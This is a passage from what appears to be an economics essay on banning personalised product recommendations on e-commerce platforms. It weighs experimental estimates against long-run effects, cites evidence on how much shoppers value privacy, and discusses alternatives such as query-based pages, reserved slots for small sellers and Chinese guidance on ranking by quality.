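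|---|---|---|
| Sellers adjust their prices | Probably smaller | Probably larger |
| Platforms build better shared pages | Smaller | Probably smaller |
| Shoppers get used to searching | Smaller | Probably smaller |
| No other shop can personalise either | Larger | Larger |
| Platforms learn less about who likes what | Larger | Larger |

A ban could reduce orders less than an experiment does, because sellers could respond by cutting prices. In the earlier example of a product worth 10 to buyers it suits and 6 to everyone else, perfect recommendations let sellers charge 10. If an experiment shows random products to a few people, the price stays at 10 and half of them don't buy. After a ban, sellers would cut the price to 6 and everyone would buy, so orders wouldn't fall. Buyers would gain 2 each on average and sellers would lose 4 per sale. Real markets are less extreme, and simulations by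 Kaye and by Calvano and colleagues give conflicting results on whether lower prices would make up for worse matches. The few sellers whose products fill a bestseller page might raise their prices.

Platforms would also have a strong reason to improve the page that everyone sees. Alibaba, for instance, could change the products on it with the season or rotate them through the day. Platforms have much less reason to improve a page that people see only if they switch personalisation off. Few people do, and those who find the page poor switch personalisation back on, so the platform may gain by leaving it poor.

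Shoppers would search more as they learned that the home page was no longer very useful. During an experiment, a disappointed customer can switch to a competitor that still personalises, which makes the platform's loss look worse even though she may lose very little. If a ban covered every shop, she would have nowhere better to go, so the platform would lose fewer customers but buyers as a whole would lose more. If it covered only the largest platforms, some customers would move to smaller shops that could still use their data.

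Experiments are least able to measure the loss of data, because the platform goes on learning from everyone else. One person's clicks help a shop choose products for similar people. If a shop needs about 2,500 views to learn who likes an unusual lamp, and half of its visitors no longer supply data, it needs to show the lamp about 5,000 times. The delay hardly matters for a popular phone charger. The same loss could happen without a ban if many people opted out, and it would then affect people who had kept personalisation on. The court argued that shoppers can always switch back, but that doesn't help people who never switched off. The damage may be modest for a large shop, though, since older browsing histories added little at Wayfair.

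A short experiment probably overstates what buyers would lose from a ban in the long run. It is much less clear that it overstates the losses of small sellers, because lower prices would reduce their income and the loss of data would mainly affect products with few sales.

### What privacy is worth

None of these calculations includes what people gain from keeping their data private. Some of the best evidence on that gain comes from experiments in which privacy costs participants real money.

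In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) gave people at a shopping mall either a $10 gift card that left no record of purchases under their names or a $12 card that did. About half of those first given the anonymous card kept it when offered the $12 card in exchange, but only about one in ten of those first given the $12 card swapped it for the anonymous one. So the share of people who appear to value this kind of privacy at $2 or more depends on which card they start with.

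In another experiment, people shopped online with a search engine that displayed each shop's privacy rating. *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (Tsai, Egelman and colleagues, 2011) found that shoppers paid roughly 60 cents more on a purchase of about $15, or around 4 per cent, to use a shop with better privacy. The simulated gain from personalisation at Wayfair was about 2.5 per cent of the median price of a dining chair. The comparison is very rough, since the products differ and the privacy rating covered more than recommendations. But it suggests that privacy could be worth about as much to shoppers as better rankings, so it would be a mistake to treat its value as zero.

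Averages also hide large differences in how much people value privacy. Suppose that in a group of 100, everyone values personalisation at 5, but 10 people value privacy at 20 and the other 90 value it at 1. If the 10 switch personalisation off, they gain 15 each, or 150 in total. Under a ban they gain the same 150, but the other 90 lose 4 each, for a net loss of 210. The option to switch off is better than a ban here, provided that the 10 can find the switch.

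They must also get some privacy when they use it. In its experiment, Alibaba withheld customers' data from the algorithm but still had it. A legal option that worked this way would give people worse recommendations while the platform kept recording what they did. Some might still prefer it because they find visible targeting unpleasant. The EDPB advises platforms to stop collecting personal data for recommendations while the option is on, which is important for people who object to being recorded.

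### Other ways to help shoppers and small sellers

A shop can respond to what a person asks for without using her history. At Wayfair, where shoppers had already asked for dining chairs, personalisation added little to sales. A page based only on the current query would probably count as free of profiling under EU law, and little is lost when people can describe what they want. AI assistants may make this approach useful in more cases, because people tell them more than they type into a search box. It is much less useful for a home page, where there is no query.

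A platform could help small sellers directly by reserving some places on each page for them. This works better alongside personalisation than as a replacement for it. In a reserved place that everyone sees, the niche lamp from the earlier example gets 20 clicks per 1,000 views, compared with 40 for the established lamp, so without personalisation the shop loses 20 clicks per 1,000 views for as long as the niche lamp keeps its place. With personalisation, the shop can use the first 2,500 views to learn who likes the lamp. It loses about 50 clicks once, and can then show the lamp to people who will click on it 200 times per 1,000 views.

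Reserving places for small sellers also requires a definition of "small". A rule based on revenue would help a new seller of ordinary chargers as much as a potter with unusual mugs, and a large company could open several small accounts to qualify. Reserving places for new products would do more to solve the cold-start problem, but large companies launch new products too. Letting buyers filter for small sellers avoids pushing poor matches on anyone, though it helps only if many people use the filter.

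In March and September 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and other agencies issued guidance calling on platforms to give more weight to product quality and service reputation when deciding which products people see, as Li and colleagues describe. Their model partly supports rewarding quality, but it also suggests that platforms may respond by no longer rewarding low prices. In the model with two types of product, a platform that rewards both quality and low prices can always earn more from sellers by weakening the reward for low prices and adjusting the reward for quality so that buyers are no worse off.

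The guidance may do little for small sellers, depending on how platforms measure quality. Ratings, sales and brand recognition are easy to count, but a new shop has none of them. In Shopify's grading of search results, for example, a perfectly relevant product with no score on these signals gets less than half marks. Return rates and checks of the product itself would be fairer to new sellers, because they could do well on them after a few dozen orders.
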